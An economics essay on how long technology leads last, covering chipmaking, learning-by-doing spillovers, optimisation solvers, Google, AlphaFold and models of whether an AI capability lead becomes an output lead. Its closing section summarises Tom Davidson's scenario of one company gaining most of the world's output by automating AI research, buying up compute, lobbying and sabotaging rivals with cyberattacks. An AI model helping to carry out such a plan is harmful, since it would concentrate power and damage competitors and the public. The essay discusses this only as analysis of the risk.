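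The gap has grown because SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs for better processes. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China, and export controls have kept such machines out since. Chipmakers can reach 7 nm with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but they can't go much further this way. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled with policies like those that worked for Taiwan and South Korea.

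### Learning by doing

Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, mainly because their yields rise. Early in a memory chip's life, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and later this can fall below 10%. A factory could then sell nine times as many chips from the same number of wafers. Economists call this learning by doing, and usually describe it with the formula

cost = constant × E^β

where E is experience and β is negative. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls when experience doubles, or 1 − 2^β.

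The best-known study of the effect in chips is *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). It used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms that sold DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and covered seven generations of chips. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how firms compete. The learning rate averaged about 20%, equivalent to a β of −0.32.

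Irwin and Klenow also estimated how much firms learned from one another. On average, each chip that another firm made added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as a chip it made itself:

E = own output + 0.3 × everyone else's output

Knowledge spread just as well between countries as between neighbouring firms, although engineers in Silicon Valley believed it passed mainly between neighbours. The study could not establish how it spread, but joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and informal exchanges between engineers were all possible routes.

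These numbers limit how far ahead a company can get through experience alone. Suppose a market has two firms, and the leader has made ten times as many chips as the follower. Without spillovers, the follower's costs would be 2.1 times the leader's. With spillovers, the leader has only 2.6 times as much experience as the follower, and the follower's costs are 1.4 times the leader's. However many more chips the leader makes, spillovers keep its experience below about 3.3 times the follower's, so the follower's costs can't exceed 1.5 times the leader's. Even without spillovers, the leader would have to make about 1,300 times as many chips as the follower to get its costs down to a tenth of the follower's.

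Leads in memory chips were also short because experience with one generation did little to help with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful benefit in only two of seven cases. Seven firms with no experience of the previous generation successfully entered the market for 64K chips, while five firms left it. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so a leader had to earn its lead again every few years.

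More recent evidence suggests that TSMC's lead could last longer. Goldberg and colleagues studied contract chip-making from 2004 to 2019 and found a similar learning rate, about 22%, and substantial spillovers between countries. But they found that experience with one process helped a manufacturer with other processes, so a leader could carry part of its advantage into the next generation. Their data identified only the country each chip came from, and they treated each country as one firm, so some of the learning they attribute to a company could have come from other companies in the same country.

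Other studies suggest that learning is less automatic. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects in memory chips after accounting for firms that make several products, and learning was strongest early in a chip's life. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes learning to deliberate work on yields rather than simply to making more chips. It also found that a company loses some of its knowledge when it moves a new process to another factory.

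### Why ASML still has no competitor

ASML, a Dutch company, is the strongest evidence that technology leads don't always erode. It makes lithography machines, which use light to print the pattern of a chip onto a wafer, and it is the only company that sells the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in commercial production in 2019. *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026) reports that ASML has sold all the EUV machines it can make through 2028.

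In a single exposure, ASML's standard EUV machine can print lines as narrow as 13 nm, compared with 38 nm for the best machines using the previous technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV). That is a gap of 2.9x in width and about 8.5x in area, though chipmakers with DUV machines can narrow it by printing in several passes. But a machine that falls even slightly short of what the most advanced chips require is almost useless for making them.

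The difficulty and expense of building EUV machines explain ASML's lack of a Japanese competitor better than export controls do. Nikon and Canon, its main rivals in lithography, faced no such restrictions and still gave up on commercial EUV machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. Some of them are the only source of what they make, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. A competitor would have to design the machine and also find or create its own versions of these suppliers.

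After building an EUV machine, a newcomer would have to make it reliable enough for a factory. ASML took 13 years to get from its first EUV machines to commercial production, working closely with the chipmakers that would use them. Three of them, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay for the research. Only a few companies buy EUV machines, so a newcomer would have to spend billions of dollars over many years for a small number of possible sales. ASML's existing customers could also keep buying machines they already knew how to use.

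China has the strongest reason to try to build its own EUV machines, because it can't buy them. Low and colleagues used ASML's history to estimate that Chinese EUV machines would reach large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. At ASML's pace, a Chinese company that is now where ASML was in 2006 would get there in 2039. The forecast rests on a single example. China could go faster because it has generous state support and knows which technical approach worked, but it also starts with a weaker network of suppliers. If the forecast is right, ASML's monopoly will have lasted about 20 years from the first commercial use of EUV.

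Announcements of Chinese prototypes are not strong evidence against this forecast, since ASML's own early machines took so long to become useful. In October, China advertised a breakthrough in EUV, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China was close to catching up. Chen (2026), in *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*, reports that American officials told ASML in June that they were worried one of its machines had reached China. Even a working machine would not give China the suppliers or experience needed to make more.

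Export controls protect TSMC's lead over SMIC, but they may shorten ASML's monopoly, because they stop ASML from selling to Chinese chipmakers and give those chipmakers a reason to support a domestic alternative. *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes analysts who thought ASML's dominance was safe from Chinese DUV machines unless the United States intervened.

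### Nvidia's lead in AI chips

The American company Nvidia designs AI chips, which TSMC makes. It has been the main supplier since around 2012, when researchers began training large neural networks on its graphics chips. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 90% in August. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) estimated that Nvidia supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power. The second figure is probably lower because it counts chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

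Nvidia's lead in raw calculating speed is small or absent. AMD's MI300X, which came out in December 2023, had about 1.3 times the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, and more than twice the memory. Nvidia's larger advantage is in software and networking. Programmers have been building on its software platform, CUDA, since 2007, and it also sells the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work together. A customer that switches to AMD may have to rewrite and retest programs that already work.

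Profit margins give a rough idea of what a technology lead is worth. According to Huxiu, Nvidia's margin is 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. If these are gross margins, Nvidia charges 4 times what its chips cost to make and the competitor charges 2.2 times. If their chips cost the same to make, customers pay 1.8 times as much for Nvidia's. The true premium could be higher or lower, because a chip shortage also raises prices.

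Nvidia's largest customers are trying to depend on it less. Google and Amazon sell their own chips to other companies, and OpenAI is developing one with the chip designer Broadcom. Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars to use other companies' chips. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter. About 150 companies are working on AI chips. But Nvidia releases a new design almost every year and has reserved much of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance is spreading from training models to running them.

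Nvidia has lost much more ground in China, where American export controls limit what it can sell. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market. The controls gave weaker competitors customers they might not otherwise have won.

### Small technical gaps and large market shares

In all of these markets, the leader's advantage in sales is much larger than its measured technical advantage. The table also includes immersion DUV machines, which focus their light through water. Low and colleagues put ASML's share of that market at 98.7%, even though Nikon's machines can print lines of the same width. ASML's machines are better in other ways, such as speed and how accurately they line up each layer.

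| Leader and competitors | Technical gap | Ratio of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Intel over other makers of server processors, at its peak | About 1.4x in speed or 2x in power | More than 19x |
| TSMC over Samsung, 2026 | Similar generation, better yield | 12x |
| TSMC over SMIC, 2026 | 3.3x in density | 13x |
| ASML over Nikon, immersion DUV | Same line width | 76x |
| Nvidia over all other AI chip suppliers, August 2026 | About 1.8x in price | 9x |

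Small gaps can have such large effects because a customer, such as a phone company that wants the fastest chip, may give its whole order to the manufacturer whose process is 15% faster. Redesigning a chip for another factory is expensive, so the customer is likely to come back. The extra orders pay for research and give the leader more experience, both of which help it stay ahead.

A tenfold lead in sales is therefore weak evidence of a tenfold lead in technology. If AI customers behaved like chip buyers, a company could sell ten times as much as its rivals without having AI ten times as capable. But AI customers can usually switch more easily, because many programs can use a different company's model after fairly small changes.

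### Which causes could apply to AI?

Expensive and scarce equipment is the cause most likely to carry over to AI. A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion, which few companies can afford, and the largest AI developers need data centres on a similar scale. Developers can rent data centres, but they still depend on chips from a few suppliers. ASML's EUV machines are sold out through 2028, so the world can't quickly add much capacity for advanced chips. A developer that reserved a large share of the supply, as Nvidia has done at TSMC, could keep a lead in compute for years even if its rivals had the money to catch up.

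Export controls could also maintain gaps between AI developers, but only governments can impose them. They hold back Chinese developers as a group and don't affect the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. SMIC's growing lag is therefore better evidence that a country or bloc could pull ahead than that a single company could.

Tacit knowledge could help an AI company stay ahead of outsiders, though perhaps not for as long as it helps a chipmaker. Many observers expected TSMC to struggle to reproduce its methods in the United States, but Goldberg (2024) reported that its Arizona factory was on track to meet its 2025 production targets. A chipmaker can evidently move much of its know-how to a new site, but a competitor without its help may take years to develop the same skills. Know-how stored in a model's weights would be much easier to move or steal.

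The slow physical work that protects chipmakers matters much less in AI. A chip takes months to make, so engineers may wait that long to learn whether a change worked. ASML's customers also had to test its machines for years before relying on them. AI developers can try a competitor's published method the day it appears, and DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own only 130 days later. To hold a monopoly as durable as ASML's, an AI company would probably need both the best software and control of something that takes years to build, such as chip factories or power plants.

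## How long have technology leads lasted in software?

A software company can improve its tools without waiting for new factories, so it might get far ahead of its competitors more easily than a chipmaker could. In a November 2008 blog post called "Fund UberTool?", the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company that tried to do this. The post was part of a long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

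Hanson imagined a company, UberTool Corp, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

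### Tools that improve tools

In Hanson's terms, tool A aids tool B if people use A to improve B. This can form a loop, as when engineers use computers to design chips for better computers. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, all the tools in it can improve quickly.

Hanson expects such bursts to end because nearly all past ones have. He counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He also argues that most tools need thousands of small insights, as well as a few key ones, to be effective. The small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. A company that keeps its tools to itself loses most of that help.

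Hanson's real test case was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart published a plan for using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that the team would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software.

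Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A word processor speeds up typing and editing, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. The gains also shrink with each round of improvement. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a 50% increase in productivity leads to a further 10% and then 1%, which brings the total to only 1.7 times the original productivity.

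A small company also gets most of its progress from outside. If it makes a share s of the progress it uses, and its own researchers become g times as productive, its overall pace becomes

pace = (1 − s) + s × g

If a company makes 1% of the progress it uses, making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. To progress ten times as fast, it would need its researchers to become about 900 times as productive. A company that makes 30% of the progress it uses would need them to become 31 times as productive.

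Yudkowsky made an exception for a tool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders do. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about self-improving AI, but it is better evidence that a company can be many years ahead in its ideas about software and gain no lasting advantage. He may also have failed for the simpler reason that most people didn't want to learn his system. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who compared it to a violin.

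### A tenfold gap in optimisation solvers

The strongest candidate for a lasting tenfold lead is in optimisation solvers, programs that find the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as the cheapest way to assign crews to an airline's flights. Many of these problems are mixed-integer, meaning that some of the quantities must be whole numbers. The fastest solvers are commercial, but there are also free, open-source ones.

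Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has compared solvers for more than 20 years. In his main test, each solver gets up to two hours for each of 240 problems and has to prove that its answer is the best possible. He averages the times, t, over the N problems with the formula

average = (∏(tᵢ + 10))^(1/N) − 10

where adding ten seconds stops very easy problems from having too much influence. The table shows how much longer an open-source solver took than the fastest commercial one. The 2011 and 2017 results, from Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, use an older set of 87 problems. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) reproduces the 2023 results, and *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* has the latest.

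| Date | Fastest solver in the test | Open-source solver | Ratio of average times |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | CPLEX | CBC | 11x |
| September 2017 | Gurobi | CBC | 24x |
| December 2023 | Gurobi | HiGHS | 10x |
| November 2025 | COPT | HiGHS | 6.6x |

The gap seems to have narrowed since 2023 only because Gurobi is missing from the latest test. HiGHS took 5.7 times as long as COPT in 2023 and has since fallen slightly further behind. Mittelmann writes in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* that Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, and that the owners of CPLEX and Xpress, another commercial solver, had already made him remove their results after 2018.

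The two-hour time limit makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. HiGHS failed to solve about a third of the problems in the latest test, and a solver that runs out of time gets the same score whether it would have needed three hours or two years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a time limit made older, weaker solvers look better in a similar comparison.

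The choice of problems can exaggerate a gap. In 2018, Gurobi advertised that its solver was 2.7 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.5 times as fast as Xpress, based on 99 problems it had picked from a set of 240. It later retracted the claim and apologised. In Mittelmann's test that June, on an older set of problems, Gurobi had been only 1.2 times as fast as CPLEX and 1.6 times as fast as Xpress.

The open-source solvers' lag in years is hard to estimate. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, on the same hardware. At that rate, a tenfold gap would be a lag of 3.6 years. But Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that algorithms for mixed-integer problems became only about 50 times as fast in two decades, which would make the lag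 more than 11 years. They think their figure considerably underestimates progress, partly because modern solvers can finish many problems that the old ones couldn't. Either lag is much longer than the one year that would now give an AI developer a tenfold lead in time horizon.

### Why open-source solvers stayed behind

Open-source developers could read much of the theory behind commercial solvers, but using it well takes a great deal of work. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one release of a commercial solver that was almost ten times as fast as the previous one. Much of the gain came from cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. The graph showing this jump labels it "Mining Theoretical Backlog" because the developers were putting existing mathematics into code.

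Most progress has come in smaller steps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers have become 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as fast since the early 2000s, counting faster hardware, and that no single technique explains the speedup. A company that pays experts to make such improvements every year can stay ahead of academics who have other work to do. GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022) says that companies specialising in continuous improvement now dominate the field.

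A rich company can remove that advantage by giving away a good solver. GAMS, which sells optimisation software, tests how quickly solvers find good answers, whether or not they can prove that these are the best possible. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) compares open-source solvers with an imaginary one that matches the best of three commercial solvers, COPT, CPLEX and Xpress, on each problem. In March 2026, Nvidia's open-source solver, cuOpt, scored about 18 times worse than the imaginary solver. In October, it scored only two times worse on the same type of Nvidia machine, although the commercial solvers had run on different hardware in March. HiGHS, another open-source solver, scored about ten times worse in both months.

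No real solver is as good as GAMS's composite. Compared with the average of the three commercial solvers, HiGHS was 3.7 times worse and cuOpt was better. GAMS ran each solver only once per problem, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but cuOpt's improvement is too large to be mostly luck. The commercial solvers are still clearly better at proving that an answer is the best possible. The composite proved it for 212 of 233 problems in ten minutes, compared with 128 for HiGHS and 86 for cuOpt.

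Nvidia has a reason to keep funding its optimization software, cuOpt, because customers need an Nvidia chip to run it. A technology lead can therefore disappear when a company that makes its money elsewhere enters the market. The same could happen to an AI company that depends on selling access to its models.

### How Gurobi caught up with CPLEX

Commercial solvers have had much smaller leads over one another than over open-source ones. CPLEX was the established leader in 2008, when three people who had been central to it founded Gurobi. According to INFORMS's *Gurobi Optimization*, two of them had in turn led CPLEX's research and development from 1998 to 2008.

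Mittelmann reports that Gurobi's developers presented their first results in late 2008, after 18 months of work, only nine of them spent writing code. By November 2011, Gurobi and CPLEX were about level. CPLEX took 25% longer than Gurobi on one processor thread, but Gurobi took 7% longer than CPLEX on 12. By 2017, Gurobi was clearly ahead.

Newcomers without CPLEX's former leaders have taken a little longer to become competitive. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes how several Chinese companies rose quickly after entering the market, starting with Cardinal Operations, which launched COPT in 2019. By December 2023, COPT took 1.7 times as long as Gurobi to solve problems, and Huawei's OptVerse, launched in 2021, took 2.9 times as long.

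Tuning can reverse differences of this size. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* found that choosing better settings for each problem made a 2019 version of CPLEX 2.7 times as fast, which put it ahead of Gurobi's 2023 result. The test favoured the adapter because its developers had used the same problems to choose the settings.

CPLEX kept most of its customers for some time after it lost its technical lead. SmartData Collective's *First Look Gurobi Optimization*, written around the end of 2010, says that CPLEX still had by far the largest market share. A business that has built its planning system around one solver has to retest everything before switching, so it may not switch for a small gain in speed.

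Today's AI developers are more like the commercial solver companies than the academics behind most open-source solvers. Even the main developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, are companies with large paid teams. The history of solvers suggests that a tenfold gap is most likely to last when the followers have far less money, or when the leader can keep its experts from leaving.

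### Google's data systems

Google's early lead in data processing was mainly in cost and scale. In 2003, its engineers wrote MapReduce, a system that divides a large job among thousands of ordinary computers and keeps running if some of them fail. Google used it to build its search index and described it in a paper in 2004, but did not release the code.

Other programmers used Google's papers to build Hadoop, an open-source imitation. Yahoo hired Hadoop's co-creator, Doug Cutting, in 2006 and was using Hadoop in its search engine by early 2008, about five years after Google wrote MapReduce.

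Sorting contests give a rough measure of the remaining gap between Google and Hadoop. In 2008, Hadoop sorted a terabyte of data in 209 seconds on 910 machines. That November, Google sorted a terabyte in 68 seconds on 1,000 machines, making it 2.8 times as fast per machine. By the following May, Yahoo's Hadoop took 62 seconds on 1,460 machines, so Google was only 1.3 times as fast per machine. When both sorted a thousand times as much data, Google was still about 2.5 times as fast per machine. Google's lead was far less than tenfold in all three comparisons, though they ignore differences in the machines themselves.

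Google kept some other systems to itself for longer. It had used Borg, its program for assigning work to computers, for about ten years before it released Kubernetes, an open-source system based on the same ideas, in 2014. One reason for the release was that Google wanted customers for its cloud business.

Catching up with Google's infrastructure was not enough for Yahoo to win over Google's users. In 2009, a year after Yahoo started using Hadoop for search, it agreed to let Microsoft's Bing supply its search results.

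### AlphaFold and its replications

AlphaFold's lead was in quality. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won an international contest to predict protein shapes that had not yet been published. Its typical error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), 2.9 times smaller than the next best method's 2.8. The next best method was typically off by about the width of two carbon atoms, and AlphaFold 2 by less than the width of one, so its predictions could be much more than 2.9 times as useful to a scientist who needs to know where the atoms are.

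A University of Washington team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with a program called RoseTTAFold. DeepMind released its own code in July 2021, so its lead over outsiders lasted less than eight months. Other researchers later trained OpenFold, a model that was about as accurate, from scratch, so they no longer depended on DeepMind's version.

DeepMind was more secretive with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. It published a paper in May 2024 but at first withheld the code and let scientists use the program only through a website with restrictions. By September, the start-up Chai Discovery had released a model with similar accuracy, and a team at MIT released another in November. Keeping the code secret gave DeepMind a lead of only four to six months, about as long as DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

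Rivals could catch up with AlphaFold quickly because DeepMind had explained its method and because the main training data, a database of known protein shapes, was public. A company with private data would be harder to copy. GPT-4 stayed first among language models for about a year, and OpenAI had published much less about how it worked.

### Google Search

Google Search has the longest-lasting lead of these cases, but mostly in users. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that its share of American searches had risen from about 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, about 15 times the 6% or so held by Bing, its closest competitor. Google's search advertising revenue was $146 billion in 2021, about 12 times Bing's in 2022, which was less than $12 billion.

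Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, but he did not find that it was 15 times better. He gave considerable weight to the contracts that made Google the default on phones and browsers. Google paid $26 billion for them in 2021, and they covered about half of American searches. Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it was the default. Some people who choose Edge may prefer Microsoft's products, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 80% and Bing's overall share of 6%.

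Mehta also cited a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it could significantly reduce the quality of its search results without losing revenue. If that was right, Google's revenue was a poor guide to how much better its technology was than its competitors'.

In September 2025, Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts, but he let it keep paying for default placement. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because chatbots might be able to challenge Google where rival search engines had failed. A new kind of product may threaten a leader like Google more than a slightly better search engine would.

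### Why a slightly better product can win most of the market

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one company can serve everyone. The maker of the best car can only build so many, so some buyers have to settle for the second best. But suppose two free search engines answer 84% and 80% of questions correctly, and every user picks the better one. The better search engine would have all the users while answering only 1.05 times as many questions correctly.

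Network effects can make a software company's lead last. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful as more people use it. In search, more users attract more advertisers, and the extra revenue pays for a better product and for default placement. Even a product with no technical advantage can stay ahead, because a rival would need users and advertisers to switch at about the same time.

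Data from users also helps a leader stay ahead. Clicks show which search results were useful, and a larger search engine receives more of the rare searches. Mehta cited a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The extra data makes less difference for common searches, since competitors receive plenty of those too.

These effects are probably weaker for AI than for search. Developers can copy a model for free, but they need chips every time somebody uses it. If the leader runs out of chips or charges more to ration them, some customers will switch to another company's model. Usage data could still favour the largest AI company, especially if its agents can learn from every job they do.

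### Technical leads and market leads

| Case | Main type of lead | Size | How long it lasted | What closed or kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial solvers over open-source ones | Speed | About 10x or more | At least 12 years | Full-time experts kept it; Nvidia has partly closed it |
| CPLEX over Gurobi | Speed | None by 2011 | About 3 years after Gurobi's founding | Key staff left to start Gurobi |
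| MapReduce over Hadoop | Cost and scale | 1.3x–2.8x per machine in 2008–09 | About 5 years | Google's papers and Yahoo's money |
| AlphaFold 2 over other programs | Quality | 2.9x smaller error | Less than 8 months | A rival team, then DeepMind's own release |
| AlphaFold 3 over open copies | Quality and access | Not comparable as a ratio | 4–6 months | A published method and public data |
| Google Search over Bing | Users | About 15x | More than a decade | Quality, default contracts and data |

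The solvers show that a technical lead of about 10x can exist in software and last for more than a decade. But the lead was in one narrow product, and well-funded competitors came much closer than the open-source developers did. It also didn't let any solver company dominate other industries, as UberTool planned to do. Solvers can't do most of the work of designing better solvers, though they help with tasks such as scheduling airline crews.

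As in chip-making, a large market lead is weak evidence of an equally large technical lead. Google's 15-fold lead in searches came partly from users' habits and from contracts that made it the default search engine.

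## Would a lead in AI capability become a lead in output?

An AI company could have a large lead in technology but a smaller one in output, unlike Google, which has kept a large lead in its market with a smaller lead in technology. If the AI company's agents do ten times as much thinking as a rival's, but it has the same factories, laboratories and on-site staff, it may produce less than twice as much. Its lead in output depends on how well thinking can replace the other things it needs, and on how quickly it can buy or build more of them.

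### Ten times the thinking

The earlier formula for combining compute with researchers can also describe a whole company's production:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, C is cognitive work (whatever people or AI agents can do on a computer) and X is everything else, such as machines, materials and manual labour. C and X have equal weight, so each starts out as half of costs. As before, ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. A higher σ means cognitive work can more easily replace the other inputs. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = C^½ × X^½, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

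Suppose C and X both start at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows how much output rises if a company multiplies its cognitive work and changes nothing else.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10x cognitive work | With 100x | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34x | 1.35x | 1.35x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2x | 10x | None |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | None |

At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/X). With ten times the cognitive work, output is 2/1.1, or about 1.8. As cognitive work grows without limit, 1/C approaches zero and output approaches 2. A company that already had ten times its rival's cognitive work would get only 9% more output from a further tenfold increase.

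The maximum also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.5, it is 1 divided by the weight on the other inputs. Cognitive work alone can therefore raise output tenfold only if the other inputs initially make up at most 10% of costs, and a hundredfold only if they make up at most 1%.

How much a company can produce depends heavily on the range of jobs its AI can do. Suppose two companies have practically unlimited AI labour, but one company's AI can do 90% of the work, measured by cost, and the other's can do 99%. The first company can produce at most 10 times as much as before and the second at most 100 times as much, so a difference of nine percentage points gives the second company a tenfold lead. The gap would be even larger if both companies moved the people they freed onto the remaining work.

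A company can also buy more of the other inputs, which a whole economy cannot do quickly. With unlimited cognitive work and σ = 0.5, the company would need five times as much of the other inputs to produce ten times as much. But if it badly needs scarce factories, their owners can raise prices and keep part of the gain.

Cognitive work could become so cheap that its sellers earn less. If the amount of cognitive work rose a hundredfold in an economy with σ = 0.5 and competitive prices, total output would double, but cognitive work's share of income would fall from 50% to 1%, so its sellers would earn about 4% of what they did before. In the Cobb–Douglas case, they would earn ten times as much as before. A monopolist could keep its price up by selling less, but competing AI companies would find this much harder.

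### Farming, textiles and computers

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI on automating remote work, Matthew Barnett compares how mechanization changed the economic shares of farming and textiles. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, but its share shrank as machines took over the work, and it is now 1–2% of American GDP. This resembles the cases with σ below 1. In industrial Britain, powered looms and spinning machines made textile production much more efficient, and the industry grew into a major part of the economy, as in the cases with σ above 1.

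Computers have recently looked more like farming. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because prices fell faster than use grew.

Better computers have also done surprisingly little for many of the industries that use them. Carmakers, for example, still have to press steel and paint doors. Jones and Tonetti's growth rates imply that total factor productivity rose about 47-fold between 1987 and 2017 in the industry that makes computers and electronics, but only about 1.7-fold in each of car-making, retail and publishing (which includes software).

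AI agents are most promising in industries whose product is text, code or advice, such as customer support or accounting, because more cognitive work can directly produce more output. Construction and chip-making are closer to the case of σ = 0.5, because a factory still takes months to make a chip, however quickly an AI designs it. Medicine is a mixture. Barnett gives the example of video appointments during the pandemic, which replaced some clinic visits but perhaps with worse care. AI research could belong to either group, since Whitfill and Wu found strong substitution between researchers and compute by one method and none by another.

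### Estimates for the whole economy

Recent studies disagree about σ partly because they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3 for substitution between capital and labour, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. Barnett instead uses estimates for substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, most of which lie between 1 and 3, though the true value may be about 4. These estimates probably make AI look too flexible, because an accountant can learn to lay bricks but a language model would need a robot to do so.

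Barnett considers σ = 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound and 10 an optimistic value. He estimates that 34% of job tasks can be done remotely. He calculates that if AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, the American economy would double in the pessimistic case and grow more than tenfold in the optimistic one. He finds the optimistic case more likely, because output fell by only about 9% in early 2020 when a third of workers switched to working from home. But the jobs that moved online were the easiest to do there, so the 9% figure is weak evidence about other jobs. A value of σ that fits a change of that size may also be wrong for a thousandfold increase in remote workers.

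*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets σ at 0.5. In its three scenarios, AI makes GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise be. In the 32% scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy is growing by 15% a year. Even if one company captured that whole gain, it would have only about a quarter of the economy. The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback from AI to research, so their GDP figures could be too low.

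In Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth is only 2.5% a year in 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks were automated in the past.

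Their historical estimates support the idea that widening the range of tasks AI can do is worth more than improving its performance at the same tasks. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened, even with all the improvements in existing machines. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

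*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't need. But once computers do all the bottleneck work, output rises in proportion to compute and labour. A company with ten times its rival's compute could then produce close to ten times as much.

Physical work is the hardest bottleneck to remove. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which every machine, including chips and robots, needs instructions from a person or an AI. Better instructions make the machines more productive but cannot replace them. A company would need to own a lot of machines to turn a very large lead in AI into an equal lead in output.

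### How one company could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson describes how a company might get them in an appendix to his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow all others. He uses "outgrow" to mean producing more than half of the world's output.

The company would start by gaining a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, which would speed up its progress and give it a temporary lead. It could then buy most of the world's AI compute, either because its demonstrations attracted more investment or because its better algorithms let it earn more from each chip. Davidson also mentions lobbying for favourable regulation and sabotaging rivals with cyberattacks. If this worked, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

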